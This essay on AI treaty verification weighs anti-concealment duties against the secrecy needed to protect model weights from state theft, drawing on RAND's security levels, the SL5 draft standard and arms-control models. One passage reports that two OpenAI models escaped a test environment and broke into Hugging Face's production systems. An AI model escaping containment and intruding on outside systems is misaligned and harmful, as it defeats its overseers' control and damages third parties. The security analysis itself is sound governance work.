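# Anti-concealment obligations in AI agreements and the protection of model weights from theft

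## Why treaty partners want visibility and security planners want secrecy

An anti-concealment obligation is a treaty duty not to hide things in ways that impede verification, which is the process of checking whether the parties keep their promises. Treaties on nuclear missiles have contained such duties for decades, and an international agreement limiting artificial intelligence would probably need one. Security specialists, however, advise AI companies to hide the layout of their buildings, the identities of key staff and the locations of their models, because foreign intelligence services may try to steal the models. A lab trying to meet both demands would have to show its treaty partners many of the same things it was supposed to hide from spies.

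### What there is to steal

A current AI model is a very large neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds text and other data through the network on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The final weights hold the model's abilities, which makes the file containing them valuable. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

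Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given enough chips and the right software. They can also train it further, for instance to remove its refusals to help with cyberattacks. "Theft" is a slightly misleading word for this, since the owner still has the original and may not notice the copy for months. The owner also cannot get the copy back. Somebody can find and destroy a smuggled centrifuge, but a weight file can be in ten places by the next morning. If the lab fixes the security flaw afterwards, that protects only its future models.

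A state might want the weights file to save money and time, because the systems that the US government's testing center evaluates cost billions of dollars to train, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the talks between the United States and China. It might also want the model's abilities, or want to study what a rival's model can do in a cyberattack. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recounts that the US government already accuses Chinese labs of a milder kind of copying called distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and gets an imitation rather than the stronger model itself, which a copy of the weights would provide.

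### What an agreement might limit, and how anyone would check

Computing power is the natural thing to limit because it requires physical chips, buildings and power lines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers two possible violations. The first is a training run that is unlicensed or exceeds an agreed number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 operations to train. The second is a data center that exceeds an agreed size. A cap on a country's total number of AI chips would follow the same logic.

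A state can do some of the checking without entering the other side's territory by using national technical means, which are its own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites. Large data centers have conspicuous cooling equipment and emit heat that infrared sensors can detect. Wasil and colleagues define national technical means more broadly, as any source of information a state can use without the other side's consent, including customs records, bank transfers, electricity data and tips from whistleblowers.

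Electricity use shows how much a verifier (another state, a joint team or an international agency) can learn this way. Suppose a site draws 150 megawatts and each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, accounts for 1.5 kilowatts. The site then holds about 100,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 40% of that, the whole site performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and passes 10^25 operations in just under three days. These round numbers are invented, but the method is real. It estimates the size of the site but doesn't show what the chips were doing, since three days of answering customers' questions may draw much the same power as three days of training. Wasil and colleagues themselves caution that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

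For the rest, the verifier needs help from the inspected party, meaning the state under scrutiny and the lab or operator beneath it. A declaration is a party's formal statement of what it has and where, which others may check. The verifier can compare it against satellite pictures, and any large site missing from it is suspicious in itself. Inspection goes further and sends inspectors inside. For AI developers, Wasil and colleagues suggest interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews.

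All of this is much weaker against a party that is free to hide. The evasion techniques that Wasil and colleagues list include burying a data center, pumping its heat into a lake, putting it inside a power plant where its consumption does not stand out, and buying chips through shell companies. An anti-concealment obligation makes the hiding itself a breach, so a verifier who finds a disguised cooling plant can complain about the disguise without first proving what the facility was used for, subject to the wording and exceptions the parties negotiated.

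The same list of evasion techniques includes secrecy measures and keeping the organization small as ways to counter whistleblowers. A security chief would call both good practice. From outside, a small team working under strict secrecy in a closed building looks the same whether it is protecting weights from thieves or hiding a training run from a treaty partner.

### One compute site

A hypothetical compute site, meaning a data center with enough AI chips to fall under an agreement, sits at the edge of a mid-sized town. It has two halls, 100,000 chips, its own substation and 400 staff. Servers in one of the halls store the weights of the lab's best unreleased model. A treaty partner sends questions about the site, and the lab's security chief reviews them and marks objections.

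| Subject | What the treaty partner would ask | What the security chief would refuse to say |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Where is it, how much power can it draw, and is there another one nearby? | Which cables and pumps the site cannot run without |
| Buildings | Which halls hold AI chips, and can inspectors walk through all of them? | Floor plans, camera positions, guard routes |
| Chips | How many are there, of what type, and how do they connect? | The full network diagram and the software that manages the machines |
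| People | Who runs the large training runs, and can inspectors interview them alone? | Names, and above all who has access to the weights |
| Models | Which models exist here, including unreleased ones, and how much computation went into each? | Which servers hold the weights, who controls the keys, what the unreleased model can do |
| Work | What have the chips been doing since the last visit? | Training code, data and methods |

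The two columns do not conflict on every line. A partner who wants to know the site's power capacity does not need the cable routes. Some engineers think that asking narrower questions can resolve much of the conflict. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes claims that a partner might check, including that certain chips only run finished models and do no training, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. The weights, the training data and unrelated details of the infrastructure would stay hidden. Amodo is a hardware firm that builds such tools, so it has an interest in concluding that this approach works, and its own system is still a pilot on a rack of chips.

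In the rows on people and models, though, treaty partners ask for nearly the same information that security planners refuse to give. The unreleased model is also a realistic example. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one of the two was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company afterwards deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Those precautions are sensible, but they would also put the model out of an inspector's reach, and this is the kind of model a treaty partner would most want to hear about before it attacked anyone.

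### Three harms of disclosure

A refusal in the right-hand column can rest on any of three fears: that someone will steal the weights, that someone will damage the site, or that a competitor will learn how the lab works. People often group these under "security", but the distinction matters because each fear depends on different facts.

To steal weights, a state attacker (a foreign intelligence or military service) must reach the file and get a copy out. It helps to know which machines hold the file, which employees can access it, and how data leaves the building. The street address helps little with an attack over the network, and somewhat more with recruiting a technician or getting close to the building. A single successful theft is permanent because nobody can recall the copy. The US research institute RAND reserves the highest of its five security levels for defense against the most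 capable state attackers.

A state that fears a rival's model may be content to delay it through sabotage, which doesn't require copying the weights. To do that, it needs to know where the building, its substation and its cooling pumps are; the location of the weight file inside the building matters less. The attacked lab can rebuild, at great expense and perhaps after deaths, and it still has the model if it keeps a second copy of the weights elsewhere. But every backup is another place from which the weights can be stolen, so a lab cannot always reduce the risks of sabotage and theft at the same time.

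The least dramatic harm is the loss of competitive secrets. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as admitting that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" and judging that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this. Nobody can use a loss curve to steal weights or cut a power line, so the only harm OpenAI accepted was competitive.

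A lab can make that sort of trade because most competitive secrets lose value as rivals catch up, but it cannot sensibly trade away the weights on the same terms. So when a lab cites the risk of theft in declining to disclose its chip count, a treaty partner has some reason to ask which of the three harms the lab actually fears. The competitive fear does have some basis. An inspector sent by a foreign government reports to a state with its own AI companies, and the Center for American Progress, which favors talks with Beijing, still thinks American labs are right to be vigilant about Chinese attempts to access proprietary technology.

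### The setting in late 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reported that more than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The experts Nolan cites say the reason for turning to government is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so each wants proof that the others are slowing too. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement.

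The two companies have since followed their endorsements with more detailed proposals. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing the rate at which models gain abilities. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. One of these, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is to place outside evaluators in the labs with access like an employee's, which conflicts sharply with security planners' wish to restrict access. Alongside the loss figures, Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits and not cross one until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

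Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and noted that labs rarely share such data. Kaplan also pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A verifier who had only the curves would therefore miss a good deal of what models learn, and would have to trust that the curves were accurate.

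There has been less progress between governments. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year the two presidents affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed, according to the Asia Society briefing. In September 2026 the two sides agreed to a new dialogue and a channel for serious incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The dialogue's November agenda included sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit that month, the two sides reached an understanding that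 humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of these understandings limits training runs or chips, and neither does the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. As of early December 2026, no AI treaty with an anti-concealment clause is in force, and one between the two leading powers does not look close. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, dismissed a pause, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause".

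In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) judged binding agreements between the two countries "probably not possible right now" but still argued for sharing some information with the other side. Sheehan wrote that leaders who know nothing about a rival's testing and safeguards will assume the rival has dropped safety to win.

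## What protecting weights from state attackers asks a lab to hide

How much a lab needs to hide depends on which attackers it expects. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level to match each. It draws on known attacks and interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. People who work on AI security now use the levels, usually abbreviated SL1 to SL5, as a common scale.

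| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget (up to) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
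| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

(Disloyal employees have much less money than the rest of their class, but they start inside the building.)

The last two rows differ more in how badly the attacking country wants the model than in which country it is. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, but only a handful at SL5.

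The claims also get weaker toward the bottom of the table. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" its attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations in its row. The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anybody, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

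### An SL5 site on paper

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5 yet. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that started work in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the task force's first requirements. The March 2026 version, 0.1, is a preliminary draft that covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

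The draft assumes an attacker from the bottom row of the table, with about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that their state has built up over decades. It also assumes a lab that is close to automating its own research. Such a lab gets more value from using a model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept a model that customers cannot reach.

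The design puts closed networks, called weight enclaves, inside a larger closed network. The outer network has no connection to the internet or any other outside system, though it can link several sites and offices over encrypted lines. Each line passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a flaw. The enclaves contain only the machines that work directly on the weights, and they run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Each enclave has to fit within a single facility. A lab may keep enclaves at several sites but may not connect them to each other, so it has to move full copies of the weights by carrying encrypted drives. A hardware cap on outgoing data makes sending the weights out over a wire impractically slow.

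Thiergart and colleagues borrow building requirements from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US rules for rooms where officials handle classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken shell with soundproofing and radio shielding. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and everyone enters through a vestibule with interlocking doors. How many of the rules apply depends on whether the lab fears only theft or also sabotage. The lab's own security chief certifies the result, but the draft leaves open whether that is worth much compared with government accreditation, and a treaty partner would probably have the same doubt.

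Nobody outside such a room can see or hear the work. Beyond that, the two documents contain fewer instructions to keep things secret than a reader might expect given their subject.

### Layout and security design

The security chief at the hypothetical compute site refused to hand over floor plans, camera positions and guard routes. RAND's SL4 benchmark supports at least part of that refusal. One of its measures is "designating sensitive details of the weight security system". According to the report's appendix, the lab should treat information about at least the significant components of that system as sensitive, store the relevant documents securely, and discuss the system only in places it considers secure.

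That wording covers the security system, which plausibly includes cameras and guard routes. It does not obviously cover a drawing that shows only which hall contains AI chips, and a lab that withheld one would be reading the text too broadly. Elsewhere, RAND treats a building's layout as a barrier. At SL3, every path from a public space to the machines should pass through at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints.

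At SL4, a lab hides some monitoring systems and their documentation from most of its own staff. It is therefore very unlikely to explain those systems to a foreign inspector.

Thiergart and colleagues add little to this. Their own guidance on layout covers physical obstacles such as fences and controlled areas around the secure rooms. They mention secrecy about documents only in passages reproduced from the US government's general catalog of security controls, which tells organizations to include requirements for protecting security documentation in their contracts and to guard test plans and evidence according to their sensitivity. A lab that also followed every government rulebook the draft refers to might be subject to stricter rules about building plans.

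### People with access

Employees are an obvious way around a closed network. RAND asked its experts to estimate how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with various methods against an average technology company with ordinary protections. For the most capable attackers, the experts put the chance of success above 80% for all five methods that work through people, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

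Both documents recommend giving fewer people access and knowing more about those who have it. At SL3, RAND would let at most 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network and at most 20 make copies. Experts disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted on the low tens for any access at all, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. Anyone with access would be screened extensively every six months, and at SL5 senior officials and people who handle sensitive material would get physical protection and counterintelligence support.

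Thiergart and colleagues sort all positions into five tiers, with the custodians of the weights at the top. Employees in the third tier and above report foreign contacts. Those in the fourth and above also give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting has limits, and that labs may need the government's help to do it well enough.

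Neither document tells a lab to conceal who these people are, but the reason to do so is easy to infer, since a spy who wants to bribe a custodian has to find one first. The caps on access make the list of names more valuable. If only 20 people can copy the weights, a spy who has the list can concentrate on them.

The inference has limits, because the labs are not hiding their senior security staff. The draft's acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO. Lists of names can also serve security. Under the government catalog, outside developers give their customer a list of everyone authorized to work on a system, so that the customer can check how they were screened.

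### Copies of the weights, and the site itself

RAND again advises labs to keep few copies of the weights and to track them. Starting at SL2, it recommends regular searches for stray copies on the lab's network. At SL3, the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed places, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. None of the measures calls for concealing how many copies exist or where they are.

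A lab might still have two reasons to hide where its weights are. The first is to protect decoys. At SL3, RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses, so that anyone who opens it sets off an alarm. A thief who saw a declaration of where the real copies are would know which one to avoid. This is not a strong reason, because many of the experts thought decoys did not work. The second is to protect weights in transit. If drives holding the weights travel between enclaves, the lab has good reason to keep the date and route secret, although the draft standard mentions only encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards".

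No measure in RAND's five benchmarks and no control in version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard requires a lab to keep the site's address secret. At the lower levels, RAND allows labs to keep weights in ordinary cloud companies' data centers. Under the draft standard, labs should consider layers of physical security when choosing a site, which in practice means finding one with enough room for fences and controlled areas.

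*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report on an investigation by the firm Gladstone AI, comes closest to recommending a hidden site. It recommends building on undeveloped land in the middle of the United States, far from cities, where spies would find the site harder to watch or infiltrate and an attack would kill fewer bystanders. It also warns that municipal records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal security-critical details.

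Both points concern people on the ground and papers in a planning office. Another state's satellites can easily find a gigawatt-scale data center on empty land, so remoteness does little to hide it from them. None of these three documents gives a lab grounds for refusing to tell a treaty partner where its data center is.

### How secure the labs are now

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people during their year-long investigation, including intelligence professionals, former state hackers and staff of the leading labs. In November 2024 they toured a working AI data center with former special forces operators. Their main finding was that all the leading American labs were "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party.

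A former OpenAI researcher reported two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them out unnoticed. The researcher said management knew of both and left them open for months. The data center tour revealed that a physical attack costing under $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months.

The claim that every lab is penetrated rests largely on the judgment of unnamed officials. The report cites public cases of Chinese espionage against American technology companies, but it does not show what, if anything, was taken from each lab. Harris and Harris also want the US government far more involved in securing AI development, and the claim helps their case. The account of the two flaws is more specific but comes from one person.

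Harris and Harris replaced many details in the public version with asterisks, including the name of at least one lab, the methods behind several attacks, the components those attacks would hit, and a number of their own recommendations. They randomized the length of each gap so that readers couldn't use it to guess the missing words. They say their sources asked them to withhold details of the cheap physical attack because the weakness was so serious and so easy to exploit. They left in a long list of general defenses, much of it similar to RAND's.

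In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well below these levels. The talk is undated but refers to a forecast from April 2025, so it was given then or later. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, also places the labs at about SL3. These are informed guesses because, as Thiergart pointed out, labs do not publish their levels.

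The essay also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release by using access the company had given a contractor. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, but hiding a building or a list of custodians would not have stopped this breach.

If the labs are at SL3, even a routine operation by a capable intelligence agency has a good chance of succeeding against them. An expert who works with the labs told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4 would take at least another year and a half to two years and a massive investment. The same expert thought labs would almost certainly need new buildings to reach SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* forecasts that, on the present path, labs will probably automate their research before they reach SL5. According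 to MATS, a research training program, the task force is now prototyping mock SL5 data centers with some of the labs.

### Secrecy against isolation

A skeptic could say that secrecy hardly matters if isolation and access limits work, and that it won't protect the lab if they fail. Cryptographers have reasoned similarly since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The reason is that a lab can replace a stolen key in minutes but cannot rearrange a data center whenever someone photographs the plans.

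RAND's own advice also suggests that defenses shouldn't depend on a secret design. From SL3 up, the outside team that tests the defenses gets the system's design and source code, and planners should assume that an attacker may have spent longer studying the system than its developers did. Labs should also build layers of defense that would each hold if all the others failed: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A secret layout could hardly count as one of these layers, because it stops protecting anything once one person reveals it. Employees, builders and suppliers all know something about a site, and 1,000 professionals with years to spend will probably find one who talks. Thiergart and colleagues expect their cap on outgoing data to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected", and by the same logic it should work even if the attacker has the floor plan.

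The best reply is that labs don't have eight layers. At SL3 a state service can probably get in, so it helps to make the service spend another month learning the system, or probe it and risk setting off an alarm. Secrecy also helps against the cheap attack that Harris and Harris redacted. They estimate that a fix costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and until the owners of vulnerable sites pay for it, keeping the attack secret is a large part of their protection. Isolating the network doesn't protect against that attack or against a custodian who takes a bribe.

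This reply is convincing for details that are specific and hard to discover, such as an unrepaired weakness, the position of a sensor, or which copy of the weights is a decoy. It is much less convincing for a site's address or power supply, which satellites and electricity data reveal anyway. A weakness also no longer needs secrecy once someone repairs it, so if a lab cites one to keep an inspector out of a room, the inspector can reasonably ask when the repair will be finished.

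Secrecy can also keep information from a lab's own government. Harris and Harris heard repeatedly that some labs filter what they tell the US government, and one former researcher said that labs crack down on staff they suspect of talking to it. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies face no such rule, so Harris and Harris suspect that the Chinese government sometimes knows more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does. If they are right, the labs' secrecy has worked better against their own government than against foreign spies. A treaty inspector, who sees only what the lab agrees to show, would be in much the same position as the US government.

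## How access that proves compliance also exposes secrets

A lab could satisfy an inspector by opening every room and every log, but states have seldom given each other similar access to their weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could save a good part of that by agreeing to limits. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side look around. But an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

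### The model

Two states bargain over how to divide a prize worth 1 in each of many periods. Both value the next period at a fraction δ of the current one, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 1/(1 − δ). One state, the verifier, offers a split or takes a costly action, such as attacking or building up its own arms. The other, the inspected party, chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. If it accepts, it can still secretly invest in new weapons, at a cost k and with probability λ of success. Everyone can see when the investment succeeds. If it has not yet succeeded, the verifier detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the inspected party is open to monitoring.

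A deal has to make cheating unprofitable. With some of the notation shortened, Coe and Vaynman's condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two states jointly save by avoiding arms and conflict, and the verifier can use it to reward compliance. G is how much better off the inspected party would be with the new weapons than if the verifier caught and punished it. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. τ_min is the lowest τ that satisfies the condition. It rises if the inspected party can arm quickly or if the weapons would greatly change the balance of power.

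Being open also has a price. Let W(τ) be what the verifier can expect from attacking or arming while the inspected party is open to degree τ. It tends to rise with τ, because visits reveal targets and weaknesses. Let R be what the inspected party can expect if it throws the inspectors out and arms. The deal is safe from both temptations only if:

1 + δW(τ) + R ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The 1 is the current period's prize, which the parties have already divided before either can break the deal. If the left side is larger than everything there is to divide, no split can satisfy both states, and one of them will do better by walking away. The highest τ that satisfies this second condition is τ_max. Where the verifier's own intelligence is not good enough, an agreement is possible only if:

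τ_min ≤ τ_max

The model assumes that inspections cost nothing, that there are no false alarms, and that accidental disclosures can only help the verifier. Coe and Vaynman report similar results with a modest rate of false alarms, or when both states can arm and inspect. The model's most important assumption is that the verifier cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns. If inspections revealed nothing useful, W would stay flat and the parties could raise τ as far as they needed, so a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

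How steeply W rises depends on what other secrets are kept at the inspected sites. Inspectors check a ban on producing nuclear bomb material by visiting a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning existing material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases, where a state has far more to hide.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear for the regime's survival. The office that had concealed the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to organize a coup at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Under the wording of an anti-concealment obligation, the obstruction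 would have been a breach, but that breach would have wrongly suggested that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily watch the shipyard. They reached no agreement on aircraft and armies, which a state could quickly expand from civilian factories and conscripts. Checking limits on those would have required inspectors, and Britain refused them. The Admiralty noted in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know.

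In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At the gate of a Soviet factory, a sensor designed by American engineers showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

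The arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases and is weak evidence of how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves. Their best evidence comes from private records, including captured Iraqi tapes and British cabinet papers, in which officials explicitly worried about what inspectors would see.

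### Two properties of a technology

A 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers failed, while the SALT I talks on similar limits succeeded in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give more weight to a change in Soviet rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spaceflight. By the 1970s its missiles were in silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites, so American analysts could tell them apart. Both explanations may be partly right, but for AI the first suggests building better sensors, and the second suggests making permitted sites look different from banned ones.

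Vaynman and Volpe generalize this with two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on how the technology looks, how it is developed and deployed, and how fast an owner could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how many military and civilian activities depend on the technology, which determines how much else an inspector might learn. They coded 24 weapon technologies on both variables.

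| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreements relying on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

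Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell a "dead zone" and expect military AI software to fall into it, though they discuss this only in their conclusion. Their data exclude technologies that are merely components of weapons, such as microprocessors, so their cases do not include a building full of AI chips.

Where a compute site belongs in the table depends on what the agreement limits. Outsiders can usually recognize a large data center, so a cap on the number or size of data centers is comparable to a cap on warships. A limit on training is harder to check, because the operator can switch chips from answering customers to training a model by loading different software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly, and that the constraint tightens as the verifier gets more access.

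Integration is high in either case. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs at once. An inspector checking a training run could learn how quickly the state can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. A limit on training therefore falls in or near the dead zone. For technologies there, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating their use instead of their possession. They concede that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

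### A toy example

The numbers below are invented and cover four levels of access to a compute site over one year. "Serious compromise" means that a state attacker uses something the access revealed to steal the weights or cripple the site.

| Access | Chance of detecting a violation | Added risk of serious compromise | Same risk with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring only | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
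| Declarations and power meters | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Visits to the chip halls | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Free access to halls, staff and logs | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.067 |

Suppose the verifier requires a detection chance of at least 0.7, and the inspected party accepts an added risk of at most 0.03. Without a filter, no level of access meets both limits. Remote monitoring and power meters stay within the risk limit but detect too little, while hall visits and free access detect enough but exceed the risk limit.

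Suppose the parties find a technical filter that lets inspectors answer the treaty question but cuts the exposure to a third of its previous level. The risk from hall visits falls to 0.017, which makes an agreement possible, though free access remains too dangerous. The example assumes that the filter hides nothing the verifier needs. If it did hide something, an agreement would remain possible until the detection chance for hall visits fell from 0.80 to 0.70.

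### Daley's feedback loop

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, thinks AI will make this bargain unstable. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. AI tools would help that body find undeclared runs, but they would also help it, or a spy with access to its files, draw other conclusions from harmless-looking reports. Usage totals over time could reveal how often a lab runs experiments, and outage records could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A state also has to worry about what better tools will find in the same data years later.

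The inspected party fears these inferences and restricts its data, which leaves the verifier less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and renews the inspected party's fear.

Coe and Vaynman's model has no loop, because the payoffs fix τ_min and τ_max in advance. Daley in effect lets both change, as better inference lowers τ_max and politics raises τ_min. Whether the parties end up further apart depends on how much each tool helps detection compared with espionage. In the toy example, suppose better analysis doubles every risk. If it also raises the chance of detection with declarations and power meters to 0.70, that level becomes acceptable without any filter, at a risk of 0.02. If it raises that chance only to 0.60, no level is acceptable, not even hall visits with the filter, whose risk would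 be 0.033.

States can escape the loop in other ways. A state can withhold details that have no bearing on compliance without making the verifier less certain. The verifier can also demand less, as Washington did in the missile talks, or the parties can settle for a narrower agreement. In Daley's own opening example, the 1963 test ban talks, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They settled on a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

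Only what treaty data add to a rival's knowledge should count against the agreement. If a rival can learn a lab's schedule from satellite images and job advertisements, it will do so with or without a treaty. Combining treaty data with public data, however, may reveal more than either would alone. Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that a new technology's effect depends partly on whether it improves monitoring from outside and whether it helps concealment. A tool that improved outside monitoring without helping concealment could make some inspections unnecessary, so the loop is a real danger but not an inevitable one.

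Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The idea extends Vaynman's third factor, demonstrable control over information. Before relying on a monitoring system, the parties would test how much it leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. The sensor at the Soviet factory gate provided something like filterability for one question about one object. Daley admits that filterability against a state is still conjecture, and expects it to slow the loop but not break it.

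### Whether AI is an easier case than missiles

In some respects, compliance should be easier to verify without exposing secrets for AI than for missiles. A state that learned where all its rival's missiles were might try to destroy them in a first strike, so the location itself can be the secret. A data center's address is much less useful to someone stealing weights. Chips can also record their own work, which a missile cannot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. One uses security features in the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Some of the technical checks would analyze sensitive data without revealing it to the verifier. If such methods work, W would rise slowly even at high levels of τ. But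 Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or lack serious testing, and that careless verification could itself expose sensitive information.

In other respects AI is the harder case. Exposing weights is worse than exposing a missile design, because stolen weights are ready to run, while a country that steals a missile design still has to build the missile. The weights may also be stored on the same machines whose work the treaty limits, so they can't be protected by keeping inspectors out of a separate building. The risk also accumulates over time. In the toy example, filtered hall visits carry a risk of 0.017 a year, which adds up to about a 15% chance of serious compromise over ten years.

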